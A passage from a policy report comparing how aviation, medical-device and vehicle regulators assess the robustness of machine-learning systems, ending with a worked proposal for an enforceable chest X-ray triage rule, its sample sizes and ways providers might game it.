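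The project also found that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. Proof, which worked for the small ACAS Xu networks, is therefore realistic for a bearing monitor but hardly for a runway camera. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is still exploring formal methods as an acceptable way to show compliance, so an applicant cannot yet assume a proof will replace testing.

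### Aviation: limits on what a learned model may do

Aviation authorities assign software an assurance level from A to E according to how much harm its failure could do. EASA will initially reject learned components at levels A and B, which cover software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, because nobody has yet established adequate ways to verify such components. For unsupervised learning, where the training data have no correct answers attached, it will accept only level D, which is for software whose failure would have only minor effects.

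Manufacturers also cannot use redundancy to avoid this limit, because EASA does not allow reduced assurance levels inside a component that uses machine learning. This rule is cautious, but it is consistent with evidence that separately built models often fail on the same inputs.

Two standards bodies, the European EUROCAE and the American SAE, are jointly writing the industry standard that is supposed to fill in the details. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before use. For aircraft, the draft covers levels up to C, as EASA's concept paper does. For air traffic control, which has its own scales, it goes one level above the highest that EASA said in 2024 it would accept. A supplier could therefore follow the standard fully and still not get its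 product approved.

According to the presentation, safety in machine learning means meeting performance thresholds, which developers should derive from the needs of the whole system. The first edition leaves out information security, so it includes no test of resistance to attackers. In 2025 the committee set up a group on information security, which is preparing a separate report.

The standard has been delayed several times. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) then gave the third quarter as the target. In late October, EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still listed a draft with a target of 31 December.

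EASA's rules are also unfinished. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet published its replies to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) announced in June that the proposed third issue of the concept paper extends the guidance to systems that may operate with no human present.

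### An approved method for a small network

In an early American application of these ideas, Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose this function because a bad recommendation would do little harm. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation.

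Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the evidence that Collins submitted:

1. The network's design, its purpose and the conditions in which it should operate.
2. The source of the training data, how Collins selected them and how it trained the network.
3. Test results showing that the network met its requirements.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy existing airworthiness rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved "issue paper". The network received no concessions for being only a small part of a larger system.

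The case shows that a learned model can pass through an ordinary approval process. Because the chosen function was harmless, the case is weak evidence about more dangerous ones. It did not address the hardest question, which is how low an error rate the FAA would demand if a pilot could not correct the mistake.

### Medical devices: testing across sites, scanners and patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI-enabled devices before sale. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is the agency's fullest account of what it wants to see, but it is still a draft, marked "Not for implementation". The final version is on FDA's "B-list" of documents it will finish if resources permit.

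The draft recommends testing on data that are independent of the training data and represent the patients and equipment the device will be used with. It also recommends that manufacturers report results both overall and by relevant subgroup, such as by age, sex, clinical site and type of scanner.

Much of this is already binding for some products. A US regulation on software that flags urgent medical images requires enough test cases from important subgroups, expressly including those defined by how the image was taken, to calculate a confidence interval for each. The hospital's X-ray classifier would probably fall under this regulation if its only job were to move suspected pneumonia to the front of the radiologist's queue.

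Subgroup results require many patients. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a manufacturer needs

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138 patients with pneumonia

for each scanner. If 2% of patients have pneumonia, that means X-rays of about 6,900 patients per scanner. Manufacturers can reduce the work by deliberately collecting confirmed cases, but these may be more obvious than the ones a hospital normally sees, which would make the sensitivity look too high.

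The FDA judges each device by its purpose, and for most devices it also compares the results with those of a similar product already on the market. Neither the draft nor the regulation sets a minimum sensitivity for all devices, which is reasonable, since a missed stroke is worse than a missed cataract.

### A retinal camera as the operating domain

Such a judgement can produce numerical targets, as it did for IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018. The software examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. Before testing it on 900 patients at 10 primary-care sites, the manufacturer set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

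The software achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, exceeding both targets. However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not show with that level of confidence that the true sensitivity was above 85%. This product would have failed if the lower end of the interval had to meet the target, so a rule with a numerical limit has to specify whether the limit applies to the lower end or to the measured value.

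The authorisation also restricted the software to one camera, the Topcon NW400. This is a simple and effective way to protect patients from distribution shift caused by cameras the model was not tested with, because using another camera is outside the authorised use. However, the restriction makes the product less useful and does not address changes in the patients.

### Medical devices: updates planned in advance

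Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device must apply to the FDA again. This discourages improvements to models, including retraining for a new scanner. The FDA therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. The FDA first finalized its guidance on such plans for AI on 4 December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

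A plan has three parts. For the X-ray classifier, they might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Adjust the threshold for new scanner models |
| Protocol for making and testing them | Collect new X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, adjust the threshold, and release the update only if sensitivity is at least 88% and specificity at least 90% |
| Assessment of their impact | Fewer false alarms on new scanners, with some risk of missing faint cases |

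If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application. Using the classifier to detect cancer, for instance, would go beyond this plan. An early example is the plan for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, which the FDA authorised in February 2020.

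With this plan, the FDA comes closest of the three regulators to a complete robustness requirement for a changing model. The plan specifies the change, the measure and the limit, and the FDA agrees to them before the manufacturer has any results. A plan like this could have covered the threshold change that corrected the recall rate in the London breast-screening trial.

Performance can decline over many updates if a protocol compares each version only with the one before. Suppose each version may be 1 percentage point less sensitive than the last. After ten updates, the device could be 10 percentage points less sensitive than the version the FDA examined, even though every update followed the plan. A fixed minimum, as in the table, prevents this.

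### Medical devices: attacks

The FDA treats attacks as a cybersecurity issue, as the AI Act does. The FDA's draft guidance includes poisoned training data and adversarial examples among the threats to AI. Since 2023, US law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a standards body for medical technology, gives more detailed advice in its report CR515, which covers threats specific to machine learning from data collection to maintenance. AAMI published it as a short consensus report because a full standard would have taken longer. AAMI (2026) announced in March that the FDA had added CR515 to its database of recognised standards. Recognition lets manufacturers refer to the report in their applications, but it does not set a minimum robust accuracy.

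### Vehicles: hazards without a malfunction

A car can cause an accident even when every part works as designed. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. From about 43 miles per hour, it could have stopped in roughly half that time.

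The software classified the pedestrian in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, was looking at a phone.

ISO 21448, published four years later, deals with hazards of this kind. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a design that is inadequate for the situation or from foreseeable misuse. It divides situations into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must find as many unknown hazardous situations as they can and then reduce the risk from the known ones.

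Developers can test each known situation and measure how often the car fails. For unknown situations, they have to drive or simulate long distances and see whether anything unexpected happens. ISO 21448 relies on failure rates but lets the manufacturer set the acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of harmful events, and work out how much testing it needs to support that criterion. The standard doesn't cover broken components or cyberattacks, which have their own standards.

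### Vehicles: safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a general claim and divides it into smaller ones until each can be supported by a test, a calculation or a record. For a car's handling of stop signs, part of it could be:

- **Claim:** the car stops at stop signs in its operating domain often enough to be acceptably safe.
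- **First supporting claim:** the camera misses at most 1 sign in 1,000. The evidence is a test on 3,000 signs without a miss.
- **Second supporting claim:** the map contains 99% of the signs that the camera misses. The evidence is a survey of the missed signs.

Together, the two supporting claims imply that the car overlooks about 1 sign in 100,000, assuming that the camera and the map fail independently. The written argument makes this assumption visible to an assessor, who can then examine it, whereas a simple list of test results would not. New signs at roadworks, for example, may be both hard for the camera to recognise and missing from the map.

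Safety cases can also miss serious hazards. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe, so they treated the work as paperwork and missed the fire hazard. A manufacturer writing a safety case also has an incentive to look for evidence in its own favour.

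UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, tries to counter this. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that the safety case must address, and it requires an independent assessment. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show that part of the argument is wrong. In the example, one indicator would be the share of signs the camera misses on the road. If that share rose above 1 in 1,000, the manufacturer would have to revise the argument even if nobody had been hurt. UL 4600 does not itself set such limits or prescribe any particular technology or test.

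### Vehicles: the new UN regulation and an older formula

The United Nations body that sets international vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must show through a safety case that their automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the company.

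A parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, takes the same approach for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires manufacturers to combine simulation, track tests and road tests, then monitor the cars in use and report on their safety. GlobalAutoRegs also describes draft guidance on how to show that a simulation is credible and which events manufacturers have to report.

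A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained, in a meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs, that both texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Neither is built around a numerical limit. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise contrasts the safety case with a single "bright-line" performance measure. A single measure would have to suit both a shuttle bus on a campus and a lorry on a motorway. But without a single measure, authorities in two countries could reach different conclusions about the same car.

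An older UN rule shows that drafters can set exact limits for a narrow function. Regulation No. 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If a slower car cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

*v* ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed. The first term is the time needed if the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows for a delay before it reacts. If the automated car drives at 60 km/h and the other at 24 km/h, *v* is 10 metres per second and the limit is 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 12 metres. The rule applies only if the other driver's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and that car keeps its speed.

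In December 2021 the German authorities approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under this regulation, for use on motorways at up to 60 km/h. An inspector can test the cut-in rule on a track without knowing anything about the car's software. Regulators could write the rule as a formula because the function is narrow and the physics of braking is well understood. The tests won't detect a camera's failure to recognise the other car in unusual light unless they include that light.

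Deliberate attacks fall under a separate rule, UN Regulation No. 155, which requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system. As in aviation and medicine, the evidence mostly concerns how the manufacturer finds and handles threats, and the regulation sets no limit on how often stickers on a stop sign may fool a vehicle's camera.

### Process evidence and its exceptions

All three regulators rely heavily on process evidence, meaning records of how a manufacturer identified risks, selected data, tested the product and planned to monitor it. They differ mainly in what they add to it:

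| | Aviation | Medical devices | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main addition to process evidence | Tests across the ODD | Results on patients, by subgroup | A safety case and monitoring on the road |
| Role of mathematical proof | Possible evidence | None specified | None specified |
| Who proposes the failure rate | Applicant | Manufacturer, for each device | Manufacturer, in the safety case |
| Treatment of attacks | Outside the first edition of ED-324 | Cybersecurity guidance and law | Separate cybersecurity regulation |
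| Clearest fixed limit | No learned components at levels A and B | None for all devices | The cut-in formula for lane-keeping systems |

The exceptions, where regulators set or accept a firm number, involve narrow tasks and harm that is easy to measure, as with a car cutting in or an eye disease that a specialist can confirm. Compliance with EASA's ban on the most critical uses is also easy to check, and the ban protects passengers without requiring anyone to measure robustness. However, it excludes good models along with bad ones.

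The value of process evidence depends on who reviews it. EASA and the FDA employ specialists who can question an applicant's choice of test data and refuse approval. Under the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, will carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A similarly flexible requirement would give much less protection there, because a company could start selling its product without anyone outside the company agreeing that the limits it had set were strict enough.

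## Turning a robustness notion into an enforceable rule

For a robustness limit to be independent of the provider that must meet it, someone else must choose the notion of robustness, set a numerical threshold and check the result. Providers can exploit weaknesses in every notion, so the wording of the rule matters as much as the choice of notion.

### Four notions and the five tests of legal usability

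The ratings in this table are judgements:

| | Proof against bounded changes | Failure rate in use | Resistance to a specified attacker | System-level fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks harm | Weak | Strong | Mixed | Strong |
| Outsiders can check it | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Allows a stated threshold | Strong | Strong | Mixed | Mixed |
| Hard to satisfy only on paper | Mixed | Mixed | Weak | Weak |
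| Achievable today | Weak | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

**Proof** tracks harm poorly because it covers only small changes in pixel values, and a new scanner or a sticker on a stop sign can change them by more. A specialist with the model file can easily check a proof by running the verifier again, and a regulator can set a clear threshold by requiring a certified accuracy at a stated distance. Nobody can fake a valid proof, but a provider can choose a distance so small that the proof is worthless. Apart from small networks like those in ACAS Xu, few models reach a certified accuracy that would satisfy a hospital.

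**A failure rate** measures how often a model makes errors that hurt people, provided that the test cases resemble those the model handles in use. An outsider can measure it without seeing the model's parameters, but needs labelled cases that the provider has never had. The threshold is a maximum percentage with a stated confidence level. Providers can meet it without reducing failures in use, by tuning the model to the test or excluding difficult conditions. A limit of around 1% is realistic for many products, but aviation's limit of one in a billion is not.

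**Resistance to attack** matters for a model used at a border gate but hardly for one used on a hospital's own archive. Outsiders can prove a violation through attacks, but failed attacks do not prove compliance. A rule that sets a threshold, such as 70% robust accuracy, also has to specify the attackers' access, time and skill. Developers can easily pass weak tests of their own, as they did with 13 defences that outsiders broke in 2020. Image classifiers can achieve moderate resistance with some loss of ordinary accuracy, but language models can seldom stop persistent attackers.

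**A fallback** is closely tied to harm because it determines what happens to the patient after the model fails. Inspectors can test it with inputs that should trigger it, though staff may be more careful during an inspection than on a night shift. A rule can limit missed errors and false alarms, but there is no accepted figure for how often human reviewers notice mistakes. A company can also get around the rule by appointing a reviewer who approves everything. Fallbacks are available today wherever a product has a safe state, such as holding an X-ray until a radiologist reads it.

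Most rules should therefore set a maximum failure rate and require a fallback. An attack test is worth adding where someone could gain from an error, and so is a proof of robustness where the network is small enough to allow one.

### Fixed rule or open-ended duty

A fixed rule might require a sensitivity of at least 93%. An open-ended duty, such as the AI Act's requirement of an "appropriate level" of robustness, leaves the details to whoever applies it. Lawyers call such duties "standards", which are different from technical standards. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) quotes the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, who argued in 1992 that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply.

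Whether a fixed rule is the better choice therefore depends partly on how often authorities will use it. If the research behind the rule costs €2 million, and the rule cuts the cost of proving a violation from €100,000 to €20,000, it saves money after 25 cases. A fixed rule could make sense for X-ray software, which many companies sell for the same purpose, but not for a product with no close equivalent.

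Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI regulation should rely mainly on requiring companies to manage risks and keep people in control throughout development and use, rather than on fixed rules. Their main reasons are that AI products vary too much and change too fast for fixed rules, and that regulators often know less than developers. A fixed rule such as a ban on using race as an input may fail because a model can infer race from postcodes.

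But they accept performance tests for narrow, well-defined tasks. They suggest that a braking system that uses AI should pass the same test as any other braking system. Flagging pneumonia on X-rays is similarly narrow, whereas a general chatbot has too many uses for one test to cover.

### A rule for chest X-ray triage

Suppose a system moves X-rays with suspected pneumonia to the front of the radiologist's queue. Radiologists eventually read every image, so a patient whom the software misses waits longer but still gets a diagnosis. With illustrative numbers, a rule could read:

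1. **Domain.** The system scores frontal chest X-rays of adults from five listed scanner models, including one bedside unit, at doses of at least 250 photons per pixel.
2. **Baseline.** On the reference scanner, sensitivity is 95% and specificity at least 90%, at a fixed threshold.
3. **Tolerance.** On each of the other listed scanners, sensitivity is at most 2 percentage points lower, and specificity is still at least 90%.
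4. **Attack.** An outside team has the model, its parameters and 20 working days. It may change each pixel by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. The system must still flag at least 70% of the diseased images that it flagged before.
5. **Referral.** The software does not score images from outside the domain. It tells the radiologist that it has not assessed them and leaves them in the ordinary queue.
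6. **Re-testing.** The provider repeats the relevant tests after retraining the model, changing the threshold or adding a scanner. It also does so if a hospital's radiologists find too many missed cases.
7. **General duty.** The provider must not design the system to behave differently in tests, and must correct serious weaknesses that the tests did not reveal.

The same version of the software has to pass every test. Otherwise a provider could submit an attack-resistant model for the fourth clause and a more accurate one for the second.

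### How many images the rule needs

To estimate a sensitivity of 95% to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, testers need

*n* = 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 456 diseased images per scanner

Testing 456 images per scanner is too few to enforce the third clause, because the drop in sensitivity is the difference between two estimates, each with its own error. The margin of error for that difference is 2.8 points, so the true drop could exceed the limit even if the measured sensitivity were 95% on both scanners.

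Suppose the provider has to show with 95% confidence that the drop is below 2 points, and a product with no drop at all should have a 90% chance of passing. The number of diseased images is then

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,030 per scanner

If 2% of patients have pneumonia, finding the roughly 2,000 cases needed for each scanner means collecting X-rays from about 100,000 patients. A product with a true drop of 1 point would comply with the rule, but it would need about 8,900 pneumonia cases per scanner to have the same chance of passing.

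The drafters could avoid much of this effort by requiring a sensitivity of at least 93% on every listed scanner instead of limiting the drop in sensitivity. The test would need about 1,220 diseased images per scanner, and a system would pass on a scanner if it missed no more than 70 of them. A system with a true sensitivity of 93% would pass less than 5% of the time, and one with 95% would pass about 89% of the time. The disadvantage is that a system with 98% sensitivity on one scanner could fall to just above 93% on another without breaking the rule.

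Testing on several scanners makes passing harder. A product with a true sensitivity of 95% on each of five scanners would pass all five tests only about 57% of the time, but one with 96% would almost always pass. Providers would therefore need to aim a little higher than the rule appears to require.

The attack test needs fewer images. With 500, a result near 70% has a margin of error of about 4 points, and the attackers' skill probably affects the result by more than that.

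### Attempts to defeat the rule

A provider might begin with the choice of metric. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin-cancer app that advertised 99.8% accuracy, which means little because melanoma is so rare. It also warns that combined scores such as the F-score hide how much weight each kind of error receives. The X-ray rule avoids both problems by setting separate limits for sensitivity and specificity.

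A provider can still raise its measured sensitivity by making the system refuse difficult images. Suppose the system misses 100 of 1,000 patients with pneumonia, a sensitivity of 90%. The provider adds a feature that refuses to score difficult images from 60 of these patients, 55 of whom the system would have missed. The system now misses 45 of the remaining 940, and its sensitivity rises to 95.2%, although no additional patient moves to the front of the queue. The rule should therefore count a refusal as a miss when the image is within the domain and comes from a patient with pneumonia.

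Training to the test is harder to prevent. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, describe how Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to meet emission limits in the laboratory. The engines emitted more than 40 times the limit on the road, and the company avoided discovery for nearly seven years. Makers of lorry engines had done much the same in the 1990s. Coglianese and Nash conclude that a performance rule can be only as effective as its test.

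A general prohibition helped in the Volkswagen case. As The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* points out, the law already banned "defeat devices", so passing the laboratory test did not make the engines legal. The last clause of the X-ray rule serves the same purpose.

A provider of an X-ray model could tune it to the test without committing fraud, by choosing the version that does best on familiar test images. The authority can respond by testing on new, secret images. But one test of five scanners requires 6,100 images showing disease, so ten products would use up 61,000 if each needed a fresh set. It would be cheaper to keep one secret collection, replace part of it each year and limit how often a provider may take the test.

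Authorities can also compare test results with results in hospitals, much as engineers can measure a car's emissions on the road. This is fairly easy for a triage system, because a radiologist soon reads every image. A hospital that takes 3,000 chest X-rays a month would see about 180 patients with pneumonia in three months. At a sensitivity of 95%, the system should miss about nine of them. If 16 or more misses in a quarter triggered a re-test, a system still at 95% would be re-tested in about 2% of quarters, and one that had fallen to 90% in about 73%. Radiologists make mistakes too, so authorities should re-test the system before imposing any penalty.

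The provider could also declare a very narrow domain. If it left out bedside X-rays, it would avoid the most difficult images, but many of the sickest patients would lose the benefit of triage. At a hospital where bedside units take 40% of the images, the system would not score any of those images.

A narrow domain can be an abuse, but it can also protect patients, as the FDA's restriction of retinal software to one camera did. The product should stop scoring images outside its domain, and buyers should know how much it leaves out. The referral clause covers the first requirement if the software reads the scanner model and dose from the image file. To inform buyers, the provider could check a hospital's recent files before the sale and report what share the system would score. The authority could also set a minimum domain for all products sold for pneumonia triage.

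Finally, the provider could set the limit ε on the attacker's changes so low that they do no harm. An ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in whole steps, so if ε were 0.4 of a step, rounding would undo every permitted change and the system would pass. The provider could also state ε in steps of a finer scale. X-ray files often have 4,096 brightness levels rather than 256, so a limit of 2 steps would allow changes only about a sixteenth as large.

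The authority should therefore set ε based on which changes radiologists fail to notice, and specify the scale on which ε is measured. It could also publish results for changes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, which would show whether a product passes at 2 steps but fails completely at 4.

### Self-assessment or outside audit

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the Act's requirements into checks that could support self-assessment or assessment by an outside body. Its list for robustness includes stress tests, detection of changes in the data, red-teaming, backup components and a way to hand control to a person.

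These checks help find omissions, but they have no pass marks. For example, an assessor examines whether red-teaming took place, so a provider could satisfy the check with a weak team. The list would work better for self-assessment if a sector rule added limits like those for X-ray triage.

Software can reduce the work of self-assessment. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) presents 43 automatic checks that run before and after a company releases an AI system and record which article of the Act each result concerns. On two business systems, the checks reproduced every finding of a manual expert audit and reduced the work by about 75%. Two systems are a small sample, and comparing a result with a declared limit does not show whether the limit protects anyone.

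An outside auditor has less reason to accept a convenient limit but needs much more than the product itself. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, drew 43 requirements for such audits from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. Comments from the practitioners led to one more requirement, about components from other suppliers. For the X-ray system, the most important needs would be:

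| What the auditor needs | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|
| A precise claim, with exclusions | Sensitivity of at least 93% on five scanners, with no claim about children |
| Sufficient access | The working system for the sensitivity test, the parameters for the attack test, and records of earlier attempts |
| Independence | The authority picks the auditor, and the provider pays a fixed fee to the authority |
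| Enough suitable data | 1,220 confirmed cases per scanner, from patients unknown to the provider |
| Information about outside components | The version of the scanner's image-processing software |
| Records of failures | Stored images, scores and software versions |
| Conditions for a new audit | The events in the re-testing clause |

An auditor who cannot get everything on this list has to draw a narrower conclusion. Without the model's parameters, for example, the auditor could still confirm the sensitivity but could not carry out the attack test in the fourth clause.

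The survey is better evidence of what an audit should cover than of what works. About 57% of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and nobody has tried the full list in a real audit. Independent review had the support of 76% of respondents, one of the lowest levels. That is not a good reason to drop it, since many respondents build AI systems and may not welcome outside inspection.

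Outside audits are slow and expensive, and there may not be enough qualified auditors for every high-risk product. They are most valuable where errors are serious and hard for victims to notice, as with a missed diagnosis. For less dangerous products, self-assessment with random inspections may be enough if the company must keep the evidence.

### One-off approval or renewal after updates

A one-off approval is cheap and predictable, but it may soon be out of date if the product changes. Paul and Nandy give the example of a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness. Three weeks after its assessment, the company updates the documents the chatbot draws on, and the share of answers with invented content rises from 4% to 9%. On their reading of the AI Act, this would not trigger a new assessment, because the model itself has not changed. The figures are illustrative, but any rule that requires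 reassessment only when the model changes would have the same gap.

If every change required a full audit, providers might delay security fixes to avoid the cost. Several practitioners in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues wanted re-assessment to depend on the risk and the size of the change. Paul and Nandy propose three levels: an automatic re-test within 4 hours, an additional human review within 48 hours, and a full re-assessment if the system shows new abilities.

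For the X-ray system, the levels could be:

- **A change to the user interface:** the provider runs the software on stored images and confirms that every score is the same.
- **A new scanner or a new threshold:** an outside auditor repeats the sensitivity and specificity tests on the scanners affected.
- **A retrained model:** the auditor repeats all the tests, including the attack.

To avoid the audit, a provider might describe retraining as a minor correction. The authority can prevent this by requiring a digital fingerprint of the model file with every update. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single parameter, so the authority could compare it with the previous one to see whether the model had changed. It would not cover the scanner's own software.

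### Numerical thresholds and false assurance

The argument for including a numerical limit in a robustness rule is that an authority can hardly prove a violation without one. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that an authority publicly set, in advance, the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of input changes it covers. The product must then pass a statistical test, which anyone can repeat without access to the model's parameters. After an update, the provider repeats the test with the same limits. Levy and Perl compare the maximum failure rate to a speed limit, which also reflects a decision about how much risk to accept. They argue that stating the figure openly is more honest than hiding that decision in a developer's design choices.

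Levy and Perl's own example shows how a rule can set a limit that is too strict to verify in practice. It applies aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours to a car's emergency braking and reports no measurements. The paper suggests using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how large the test must be. If each image counts as one trial, even a test without failures would need about 2.3 billion billion images for 99% confidence. The method they recommend, RoMA, estimates failure rates by fitting a bell curve to the model's scores under random changes. On small aircraft networks, its results were within 1% of exact calculations. That is close enough to check a limit of 5%, but it does not show that RoMA can measure a rate of one in a billion. Levy and Perl also make clear that RoMA doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

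Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform thresholds cannot work across the AI Act's many high-risk uses. Whether a product passes depends on which metrics were chosen, how they were combined, and which patients were included in the test. The right threshold also depends on the product's role. They suggest that software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while software that supports a family doctor might need a lower threshold. Owotogbe and colleagues similarly advise certification bodies to set common requirements for evidence rather than mandate a single test, metric or threshold.

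These arguments are strong against a single number for all AI products but much weaker against a number for a specific use. A rule that names the task, the scanners, the patients and the metric settles most of the choices that worry Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. Buyers may still wrongly assume that a product that passes is safe in every respect, so the certificate should state what the test left out. The general duty must also remain in force, so that passing the test does not excuse a provider that knows of a serious weakness.

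Without numerical requirements, authorities can still enforce duties to keep records, report failures and obtain an outside audit. For general chatbots, such duties may be the best available option. But compliance shows only that a company followed a procedure, and a company can follow a good procedure and still sell a product that fails too often.

### Who should choose the threshold

Suppose a country takes a million chest X-rays a year and 2% of the patients have pneumonia. Each percentage point of sensitivity affects 200 patients, so setting the minimum sensitivity at 93% instead of 95% could mean that 400 more people a year wait longer for treatment. Someone with public authority has to decide whether that is acceptable.

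Parliament has that authority but changes laws slowly. A number in a statute can work when it depends on something stable, like the physics of braking in the UN's lane-keeping regulation. The sensitivity that X-ray software can achieve will probably change within a few years, so the statute should name the measure and let a public authority set and revise the number.

Committees that write technical standards are well suited to deciding how to measure performance, including how to select test images or calculate a confidence interval. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, however, European standards usually avoid difficult value judgements, so the standards for the AI Act will probably describe procedures and leave providers to set the limits. A body that answers to the public should decide whether 400 delayed patients are too many.

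Providers know their own products best, and an authority that guesses could set a limit that no product meets, or one that every product meets easily. But providers also gain from lenient limits. Paul and Nandy suggest a compromise in which the threshold depends on the provider's documented baseline and on a minimum that reflects the state of the art. One simple version would be:

threshold = the higher of (baseline − tolerance) and the minimum

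With a tolerance of 2 points and a minimum of 93%, a product with a baseline of 98% would have to stay above 96%, and one with a baseline of 94% would have to stay above 93%. This rule prevents a good product from getting worse unnoticed, but it gives providers a reason to understate their baseline, so an auditor should measure the baseline.

For X-ray triage, the health authority could set the minimum after publishing its estimate of how many patients would be affected. It should consult patients and radiologists as well as manufacturers. Tamponi and colleagues note that the tolerance should be smaller where errors do more harm, as in clinical decisions. This is another reason to set the tolerance separately for each use. If the authority doesn't yet have enough data, it can first require providers to declare their own thresholds and report results in a common format, then set the minimum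 once it can compare products.
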